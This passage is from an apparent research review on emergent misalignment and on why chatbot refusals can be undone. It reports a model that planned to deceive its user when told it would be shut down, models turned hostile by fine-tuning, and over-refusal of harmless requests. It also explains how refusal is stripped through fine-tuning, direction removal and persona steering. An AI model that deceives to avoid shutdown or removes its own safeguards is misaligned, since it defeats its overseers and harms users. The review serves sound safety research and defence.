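They then had another model tidy the text of pages like these and write a matching question for each, and fine-tuned three of the models on the results. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, fine-tuning on them produced a rate as high as 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. The model that reached 10.4% had a rate of 4.0% when fine-tuned on similar data inspired by random pages,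 so the villainous content also made a difference.

This doesn't show that nasty human writing is safe to train on. GPT-4chan learned to write hate speech from human posts, though that was imitation rather than emergent misalignment, since the hatred was in the data. The models may have become incoherent because web pages make poor chatbot answers. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording made the difference. Most people who build an edgy persona have a language model write the examples as questions and answers, so their data has both.

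### Do all the model's personas get worse?

A model trained on insecure code might also become worse at playing any character. Costa and Vicente proposed this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026). They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models play 100 characters, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times, rating each item from 0 to 5.

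After the models were trained on insecure code, the characters' opinions became cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Characters also contradicted themselves more. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, GPT-4o's ten answers differed by at least four points, compared with none before training. The models did not do detectably worse on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions about numbers perfectly.

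Harmless training also caused much of this damage. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by 60% after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code. Degraded personas can't be the whole cause of hostility, because the models trained on secure code also degraded but didn't become nearly as misaligned.

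One finding counts against the idea that training on insecure code simply switches a model to a villain persona. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' answers gave little weight to care and fairness. But most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly all the moral values highly, including those two. The team also looked inside one Qwen model and found that its characters varied in fewer ways after training on insecure code, mainly in the last layers. However, they trained only one copy on each dataset, and the difference from training on secure code was tiny when averaged over all the layers.

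This suggests that an edgy persona could fail by losing its subtlety rather than by becoming hostile. The chatbot might start insulting people where it used to tease them.

### Unfiltered or malicious?

Some researchers doubt that the insecure-code model is hostile at all. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a team that trained its own copy and asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The model replied that it would make kindness mandatory and build a network of "empathy centers". When asked to act drunk, it told the story of Oedipus in slurred speech, and it talked to a Muslim user about God as if it were Muslim too.

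The team's theory is that fine-tuning broke the controls OpenAI added in post-training, so the model was slipping back towards plain text prediction. People say some awful things on the internet, and a model that imitates them will too. To test this, the team collected 100 answers from each model to questions about religion and being drunk, and had GPT-4o judge whether a human had written them. The insecure-code model's answers seemed much more human than the original model's.

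Evans replied that this was the wrong comparison. All the fine-tuned models in the original study had become less coherent, including the one trained on secure code, but only the one trained on insecure code had become misaligned. The useful test would be whether the insecure-code model sounds more human than the secure-code model. The post's authors agreed that this was worth looking into. They had also said that their theory didn't explain the results from number lists.

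The two readings predict different things:

| Observation | If the model is only unfiltered | If it has taken on a hostile character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it still refuse harmful requests? | Rarely | Possibly | Mostly yes |
| Is a model with no refusal training broadly hostile? | Yes | No | No, apart from a few narrow areas |
| Does insecure code make a base model hostile? | No, since it has no controls to lose | Yes | Yes |
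| Does the insecure-code model sound more human than the secure-code one? | Yes | Not necessarily | Nobody seems to have tested this |

Evans says the model mostly refused harmful requests, unlike a comparison model trained to accept them. A second result comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query. Evans also reports that base models became even more misaligned than chatbots when researchers tested both in the same way, although the researchers had to phrase the questions like coding tasks to get anything except code.

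These results make it unlikely that lost controls are the main cause, but the forum post is partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that features for refusing and for being an assistant had weakened, and that strengthening one assistant feature in a misaligned Llama model cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. The model seems to lose some of its old character as it picks up a new one.

"Malicious" also suggests a steadier purpose than most of these models have shown, since the same question can get a vile answer once and a normal one the next time. A model that consistently did harm over a long task and hid it would be stronger evidence of malice. There are hints of this in a reasoning model Evans describes, which was trained on harmful medical advice. When told it would be shut down, it only sometimes wrote out a plan to deceive the user and then responded with a command that might not have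 worked.

### The ten-dollar "monster"

The most widely read version of this research was probably a June 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*. Berg and Rosenblatt spent $10 and 20 minutes fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about what future it wanted for various groups of people. The original model's answers were all positive. The fine-tuned model's answers sometimes described a future in which Jewish people or white people were eradicated, and one described members of Congress as puppets under its control.

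The fine-tuned model was extremely hostile to Jewish people nearly five times as often as it was negative about Black people. It gave hostile answers to 7% of questions about Muslims and 10% of questions about Arabs. Al-Sibai suggests in *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster* that developers had suppressed some kinds of hatred more than others. The differences could also come from how much hatred of each group was in the pre-training data, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

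The demonstration fits the earlier research, and the low cost is plausible. But the training data may have been longer than the "handful of pages" the essay describes. If GPT-4o cost about as much to fine-tune as GPT-4.1, $10 would pay for 400,000 tokens, which is several hundred pages.

Berg and Rosenblatt concluded that they had exposed something already in the model. They liken the model to a Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, with safety training as a friendly face painted on top. But they compared their model only with the original GPT-4o, not with a copy trained on secure code or a version without safety training.

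Wang and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without refusal training and found that 7% of its answers were misaligned, in a few narrow areas. Alarmingly, it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users, but it showed no general hostility, which it should have shown if safety training only hid a hostile model. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made both this model and the safety-trained version hostile. They ended up about equally misaligned, so having safety training to remove made little difference.

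A weaker version of the claim is true. GPT-4o can represent hateful characters, probably because its training data included so much writing by and about hateful people, and a cheap round of training can bring one out. It can represent kind and boring characters just as well, so there is no reason to call the hateful one its true self. OpenAI also got its insecure-code model back to 0% misaligned answers by training it on 120 examples of good code, which is evidence against the essay's view that further training is only cosmetic.

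## Why is refusal so easy to undo?

Six small updates to Llama 2-Chat's weights made it answer most harmful requests. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this fragility, based on the first words of an answer, a simple pattern in the model's internal signals, and the persona the model is playing. All three are hypotheses, and most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, because outsiders can't look inside closed ones.

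### The first few words of an answer

Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a test set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that the model's safety depends mostly on these opening words, and that safety training changes little else. They call this shallow safety alignment.

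Their simplest experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models' training data contains plenty of refusals, so they can complete a refusal once it has been started. Safety training could therefore reduce harmful answers just by making such openings more likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

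To find out whether it does, the team compared each safety-trained model with its base model one token at a time. They gave both models the same harmful request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, then looked at the probabilities each assigned to the next token. They measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{safe}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

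The sum runs over every possible next token *w*, and *D* is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose the only options are a refusing word and a complying one. If the safety-trained model gives them 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 30% and 70%, *D* is about 1.14. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% in one model and 55% and 45% in the other, *D* is about 0.005.

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2-Chat continued it harmfully about half the time.

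This helps explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. If a model gives a token in a training example the probability *p*, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the increase there is close to its maximum. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. When the team limited how much training could change those probabilities, most of the refusals survived. This is better evidence that the opening matters than how quickly the refusals disappeared.

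Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to the data. People who write example refusals don't write answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. After "I'm sorry, I cannot", the base model already assigns a high *p* to the rest of a refusal. The later tokens therefore get a weak push, and most of the learning happens at the start. Their proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability rose sharply after the opening but only to roughly 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The effect in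 those models is therefore milder than the one in the proof.

Newer training methods can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard form between the 20th and 100th tokens, with an average of 9.0 compared with 3.3 across three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that safety training based on a model's written reasoning changed the model's token probabilities throughout its answers to harmful requests, but barely changed them in its answers to ordinary requests. Qi and colleagues' measurements on models from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not apply to every current model.

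But fine-tuning can also undo safety training that has a deeper effect. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2-Chat to return to refusing when its response began harmfully. The model then continued such responses only about 3% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safeguards. Shallowness seems to better explain how quickly refusals disappear than why fine-tuning can remove them.

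### A direction for refusing

A language model's internal signals, called activations, pass through a stack of layers that each adjust them before the model picks the next token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in these activations had surprisingly strong control over whether a model refused.

They recorded the signals for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, just before the model began to answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

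$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Real signals contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the signals average (3, 4) for harmful requests and (3, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (0, 4), which has the direction (0, 1). The first number is the same in both averages, so it doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

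To remove a direction from a signal, the researchers subtract the signal's projection, meaning the part of it that lies along that direction. If *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For the signal (3, 4) and the direction (0, 1), the product *h* · *r̂* is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), the same as the harmless average. This removes the information that marked the request as harmful and keeps the rest.

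Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 chatbots from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses might be dangerous.

General ability barely changed. The largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of the original version on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, but lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a cautious model might decline to answer them.

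The direction didn't fully control refusal in every model. On a separate test, the altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of requests without their usual system prompt, but to only 4% to 23% with it. Models from the Qwen family showed no such difference. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent harm or danger, in which case removing it would stop refusals by keeping the model from detecting danger.

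Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in a model's internal signals. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the signals still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer got longer, a simple classifier could recognise the harm more easily from the model's internal signals, though mainly at special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. These signals can apparently still indicate harm long after the point where the model would normally have refused.

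### More than one dimension

The word "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title now looks too strong. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that controlled refusal. In each model, they found up to five directions at right angles to each other, and any mixture of these in positive amounts also controlled refusal. The set of such mixtures is called a cone. Among Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones had cones with more dimensions.

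They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one from a model's early layers weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms the signals in complicated ways. When they searched for directions without this interference, they still found several. Removing more of these at once had a larger effect, which suggests refusal has several partly separate mechanisms.

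Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked at the different reasons a chatbot might have for declining. They calculated directions for 11 groups of requests, including requests for help with crime, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

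$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Yet steering along any of them had much the same result, with the model refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Some directions produced moral judgements, while others produced legal warnings or short expressions of confusion.

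Joad and colleagues think the directions share a core that controls whether the model refuses, along with more specialised features that shape its wording. If they're right, an edgy chatbot could learn to refuse rudely without losing the core, but the team didn't test rude refusals. The core also doesn't control every refusal, since models still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests after the team removed the safety direction.

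### A compliant persona

A model's persona may also affect whether it refuses. To test this, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a "compliant" persona. They found the persona's direction by the same subtraction of averages, this time between prompts that told the model to answer fully and prompts that told it to withhold information. They then gave both models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

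Steering cut Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. The researchers then tried to restore them by blocking the persona direction, using the same projection as Arditi and colleagues.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering towards the compliant persona | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, and blocking the persona direction at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
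| Steering, and blocking it two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, and blocking it four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Steering, and blocking a random direction two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The 96.8% is less impressive than it looks. Steering adds a multiple of the persona direction *v*, and blocking at the same layer takes it straight out again. If *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1 and *α* is the strength of the steering, then

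$$(h+\alpha v) - \big((h+\alpha v)\cdot\hat v\big)\hat v = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The refusals were expected to come back because the steering term has disappeared. Blocking the direction two layers later is a better test, because by then the steering could already have affected the model's computation. That still restored 85.9% of Llama's refusals, while blocking a random direction had no effect.

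A low refusal rate also exaggerates how helpful the steered Llama was to a wrongdoer. Of its answers that weren't refusals, 57% weren't harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off topic. The steered models answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, so the steering hadn't broken them altogether.

The compliant persona's direction points slightly away from the refusal direction. The cosine between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. Directly opposite directions would be at 180 degrees, so the persona doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal, though a strong push towards the persona would remove some of it. Wollschläger and colleagues' result also means that near-right angles can't rule out an effect in later layers.

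Zhong and Li suggest that the model still detects requests it should refuse, and that the persona then determines whether it refuses. Their evidence comes from adding the refusal direction back to the steered Llama. Adding it before the steered layer left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it at one later layer raised them to 42.8%, and at two later layers to 65.5%.

In the early test, however, one safety classifier marked 98.1% of those answers as unsafe, while another judge model found almost no harmful information in them. The added direction may have damaged the answers in some other way, so it is hard to conclude much from this test about the order of events inside the model.

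Calling this direction a persona is also questionable, because Zhong and Li built it by contrasting answering with withholding. It may represent willingness to answer more than a character, and it did not represent sarcasm, profanity or hostility. Their experiment shows that refusal depends on something besides the refusal direction, but it does not show that any change of character would weaken refusal.

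### How far is an edgy persona from the Assistant?

Anthropic's assistant axis comes closer to what most people mean by a persona. To find it, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and subtracted the average signals of the roles from those of the ordinary Assistant. They also compared the Assistant with 240 personality traits, and in Llama the five least similar were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant.

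Jailbreaks that gave the models a harmful character succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Without the character, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the same kinds of request. Steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly by making the models redirect the conversation to something harmless rather than refuse. Steering them away from that end slightly increased harmful answers.

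The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping. It sets a floor *τ* under the part of the signal that lies along the axis *v*:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

If *v* has length 1 and the floor is 2, capping raises a signal component of 0.5 along the axis to 2 and leaves a component of 3 unchanged. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The team concluded that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

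An edgy chatbot won't necessarily help criminals. In another test, Qwen answered a harmless question in character and then received a harmful request. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The danger of an edgy persona probably depends more on what kind of character it is than on its distance from the Assistant.

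Zhong and Li calculated an assistant axis for their two smaller models and found that it was nearly at right angles to both the compliant persona and the refusal direction. A chatbot might therefore become compliant while still sounding like an ordinary assistant, as the polite unfiltered models do, or it might move away from the Assistant and keep refusing. The angles can't show which outcome a given set of training examples will produce.

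### Do the explanations compete?

The three explanations mostly describe the same event at different levels. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction just before the answer begins, when the model selects its opening words. The direction could help make "I cannot" likely, and the persona could affect whether it does. Once the model has begun to refuse or comply, it tends to continue.

Much of a chatbot's refusal behaviour may exist before safety training. Kissane and others, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse some harmful requests, and that refusal directions taken from chatbots also work in base models. Anthropic found that personas vary in nearly the same main ways in Gemma's base model as in the chatbot. If safety training mostly strengthens existing patterns, a small amount of further training could weaken them again.

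The explanations differ on what would protect a model. If the opening words of a reply are the main weakness, keeping them unchanged during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. If the persona matters more, fine-tuning could leave the refusal direction intact and still produce a character that complies with harmful requests. The 2023 experiment with an obedient identity fits both explanations because it changed the chatbot's character and its opening words together.

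Emergent misalignment complicates the persona explanation. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests, even though the toxic persona feature that OpenAI identified had become more active. A model can evidently take on a hostile persona and still refuse most harmful requests.

### From steering to fine-tuning

Steering can show that a direction affects refusals, but not that fine-tuning changes the same direction. Researchers have to fine-tune a model and look inside it afterwards to test that. Steering may also push the model's internal signals into a state that ordinary training would never produce, which could be why so many of the steered Llama's answers made no sense.

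Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests activated the model's original refusal directions less and less. The researchers also recalculated these directions at several points during training and found that they had moved. Both changes closely tracked the rise in harmful answers.

Ordinary training data can also move the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it while three models learned to follow everyday instructions. It drifted in all three, and most of the change had happened after as little as one pass through the data. This drift could explain why harmless datasets such as Alpaca weaken refusals, though the paper presents that only as a guess.

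These measurements make it likely that fine-tuning and steering affect some of the same internal mechanisms, but they are still correlations. Training that makes a model comply probably changes many signals at once, and some of those changes could be side effects. None of these teams fine-tuned a model to be sarcastic or profane. A useful experiment would train a model on harmless edgy replies and track its opening words, its refusal directions and its position on the assistant axis in the same run.

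### Would larger models be the same?

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion weights. GLM-5.3 is far more capable than any of those models, and direct editing still removed most of its refusals. This is a good reason to think that refusal stays fairly simple in large models, even if it has more dimensions in them.

Qi and colleagues made their token-by-token comparisons on models with about 7 billion weights, and Zhong and Li tested two models of about the same size. Zhong and Li warn that larger models, and models that write out their reasoning, may behave differently. Joad and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion weights and make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, which might have more backup mechanisms for refusing.

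The assistant axis appears in models of 27 to 70 billion weights, but none was among the most advanced of its time, and the researchers didn't test any with reasoning switched on. A reasoning model can consider a request at length before it starts its answer, so its refusals may depend less on a few opening tokens. But training can also change that reasoning. OpenAI removed nearly all the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, even though it reasons before answering.

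## Can the voice change while the safeguards stay?

It depends on who does the training. A developer who wants a sarcastic chatbot that still refuses dangerous requests can choose data and methods that protect the refusals, and several of these work fairly well on small models. Someone who wants to remove the refusals won't use them. Stopping that person requires safeguards that survive a deliberate attack, and nobody has yet built any that do so reliably.

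### What a character does to refusals

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average.

Copies playing villains refused the fewest harmful requests. The one playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5%, while the one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Copies playing cheerful characters can also be unsafe. In one example, a model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

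The team didn't train a copy on the same answers in a plain voice, so some of the average loss of safety may come from the extra training. Extra training can't easily explain the 65-point gap between Krueger and Hawking. Characters also have opinions and histories, so the experiment tests more than tone.

Zhao and colleagues then compared ways of limiting the damage, using ten of the characters and three models. The table gives the average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests.

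| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.1% | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| Character only | 73.0% | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| Character, with refusal examples added | 76.7% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Character, with SaRFT (the team's own method) | 87.1% | 92.0% | 95.2% |

The models played their characters about equally well under all three kinds of training, at least by a crude measure of overlap with reference answers.

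### Adding refusals to the data

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which a model often gave safe answers to about 95% of harmful requests when refusals made up about 5% of its training data.

The gains in the table are much smaller, and Gemma got worse. One possible reason is the voice of the refusals. Most refusals in Bianchi's collection open with a stock apology, so a model could learn to refuse as the ordinary assistant but comply as the character. The warm models that kept their refusals had learned to refuse in their new voice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a test would be cheap to run.

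The choice of refusals matters as well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that adding randomly chosen safety examples gave very inconsistent results and sometimes made models less safe. Examples worked better when they covered requests that the model was currently getting wrong. To find these, the researchers compared a model's internal signals *h* for each request and answer with its average signals for refusing (*c*₁) and for complying (*c*₂):

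$$R = \cos(h, c_1) - \cos(h, c_2)$$

They calculated *R* twice for each request, once with the example refusal and once with the model's own answer. If the refusal scores 0.30 and the model's answer scores −0.20, the gap is 0.50 and the model can learn from the example. If the model already refuses and scores 0.28, the gap is only 0.02. They kept the examples with the largest gaps. When these made up an extra 1% of the data, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 13.7% of the time across seven training tasks, compared with 59.2% when the same number of examples were chosen at random.

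Adding refusals to the training data can make a chatbot refuse too much. Kim and Kim describe a model that declined to explain how to blow up a balloon in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and varied the wording of the refusals. When the refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered only about 40% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. When the refusals gave only a reason that named the particular harm, it answered 72% to 80%, but it also complied with 4% to 5% of harmful requests instead of 2%.

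This helps developers building an edgy persona, since a sarcastic refusal would drop the stock apology anyway. The refusal would still need to explain what is wrong with the request, because a bare insult teaches the model little about which requests to refuse.

Developers can also train the model on harmless requests that look risky, paired with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights refused 32–36% of plainly harmless requests after training on difficult harmful ones. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks, the refusal rate fell to 14–17%. The model became more useful but modestly less safe, as the success rate of attacks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

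### Limiting how far the model can move

A developer can also change the training itself, so that it penalises or slows any movement away from the original model. The researchers who found that Llama 2-Chat's safety depended mostly on its opening words built a loss that protects those words. It multiplies the usual push on each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right)$$

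where *p*₀ is the token's probability in the original model and *p*_θ is its probability now. At the start of training the two are equal, so the weight is 1. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as before. With a *β* of 2, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to about 0.02, and learning at that position nearly stops. With a *β* of 0.1, which they used for all later tokens, it is still 0.89.

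After ordinary training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests. With the protected opening, the rate was 4.6%. When the model was trained on the ten examples of an obedient identity, the protected opening reduced the rate from 79.5% to 8.1%. The model still learned useful tasks, though not always as well. It scored 50.1 for summarising conversations, compared with 51.7 after ordinary training, and solved 37.4% of a set of maths problems, compared with 41.7%.

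But much of an edgy persona's voice is in its opening words. If "Oh, brilliant" can't replace "Sure, I can help", the chatbot may sound polite for five words and sarcastic after that. This is a guess, because the team didn't train any personas. Researchers are still refining the general idea. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraining a small set of safety tokens.

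SaRFT gets around the problem by restraining the model on some examples and not others. For each training answer *y* to a prompt *x*, Zhao and colleagues calculate two scores:

$$s_{\text{role}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *p*_role comes from the original model with a description of the character in its prompt, and *p*_unsafe comes from the same model with unsafe instructions added. If an answer becomes twice as likely with the character description and three times as likely with the unsafe instructions, the scores are 0.69 and 1.10. The method flags the answer because the unsafe score is higher. The model still trains on every example, but on the flagged ones, training also penalizes it for moving away from its original token probabilities.

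About 41% of Gaston's examples were flagged, against 20% of Hawking's, and Gaston's flagged examples were noticeably more abrasive than the rest. Most of the benefit came from the penalty itself. Applying it to randomly chosen examples raised Llama's refusal rate from 73.0% to 82.9%, and choosing the examples carefully added about four more points. SaRFT was much less effective against jailbreaks. Llama refused 78.8% of them before training, 62.5% after SaRFT and 46.1% after ordinary character training.

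### Supplying the bad trait during training

Edgy data often mixes traits a developer wants, such as sarcasm, with traits they don't, such as contempt for the user. Two methods from 2025 try to separate them by switching the unwanted trait on during training and off afterwards. Training changes the weights most on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Switching the trait on makes contemptuous words more likely, so training on them changes the weights less.

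Chen and colleagues' version uses persona vectors, which are activation directions for traits such as flattery. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method preventative steering. The developer steers the model towards the unwanted trait during training, so the vector supplies that trait while the model learns the rest of the data. The developer then stops steering before release.

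Inoculation prompting does the same with a prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. During training they used a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish, then removed it afterwards. The model then answered in English and often in capitals. It used capitals somewhat less than after ordinary training, so the method can also suppress part of what the developer wants.

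The same team trained a model on insecure code with a prompt describing a "malicious, evil assistant", which removed nearly all of the emergent misalignment. The model still learned to write insecure code. The prompt also worked on a dataset in which the chatbot professed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. That data contained nothing harmful but had caused some misalignment without the prompt, so training a deliberately weird persona may carry a similar risk.

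For a sarcastic chatbot, the training prompt should therefore describe cruelty, not sarcasm, or it may suppress the voice as well. The prompt also has to produce the trait, and a safety-trained model can refuse. In one of Riché and colleagues' tests, the goal was to teach a model to write in capitals from training answers that also contained hate speech, without teaching the hate speech. Inoculation prompting failed because the model refused to write hate speech on request. Preventative steering worked in two of three tests of this kind, and the team's own method worked in all three. Their method trains a small LoRA add-on to have the bad trait, attaches it during the main training and removes it afterwards. Over all nine of the team's tests, however, the margins of error were too wide to show how much better this method is.

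### Repairs that hide the problem

A developer who finds that training has made a chatbot hostile can try to retrain it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repaired their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave only one bad answer, an ambiguous one. Training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, also reduced misalignment, to 0.5%. They report that this kind of repair generally takes a few hundred harmless examples.

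The model repaired with health advice was more likely than the other to go on writing insecure code, so that training seems to have suppressed the general hostility without undoing its cause. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to its original level after either repair. Wang and colleagues say their result may not apply to other types of misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether any misalignment remains after such repairs. They asked models the usual open-ended questions, then repeated them with cues from the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as code.

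| Attempted fix | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Giving a good reason for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Dilution looks the worst of these, because a developer who ran only the standard test would think the model was fine. Retraining afterwards removed nearly all of the effect, though it took 10,000 examples rather than 120. The bottom row covers the educational version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed harmless in the original study. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, so the effect varies between models.

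Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, and people building edgy chatbots would naturally use the cues that trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, then tested it with various system prompts. A prompt telling the model to be blunt and unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" produced especially high rates of misalignment, but had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. In another experiment, they inoculated models against data that would make them identify as Hitler. Telling the models to be funny when role-playing then had no effect on some copies, but made others call themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time.

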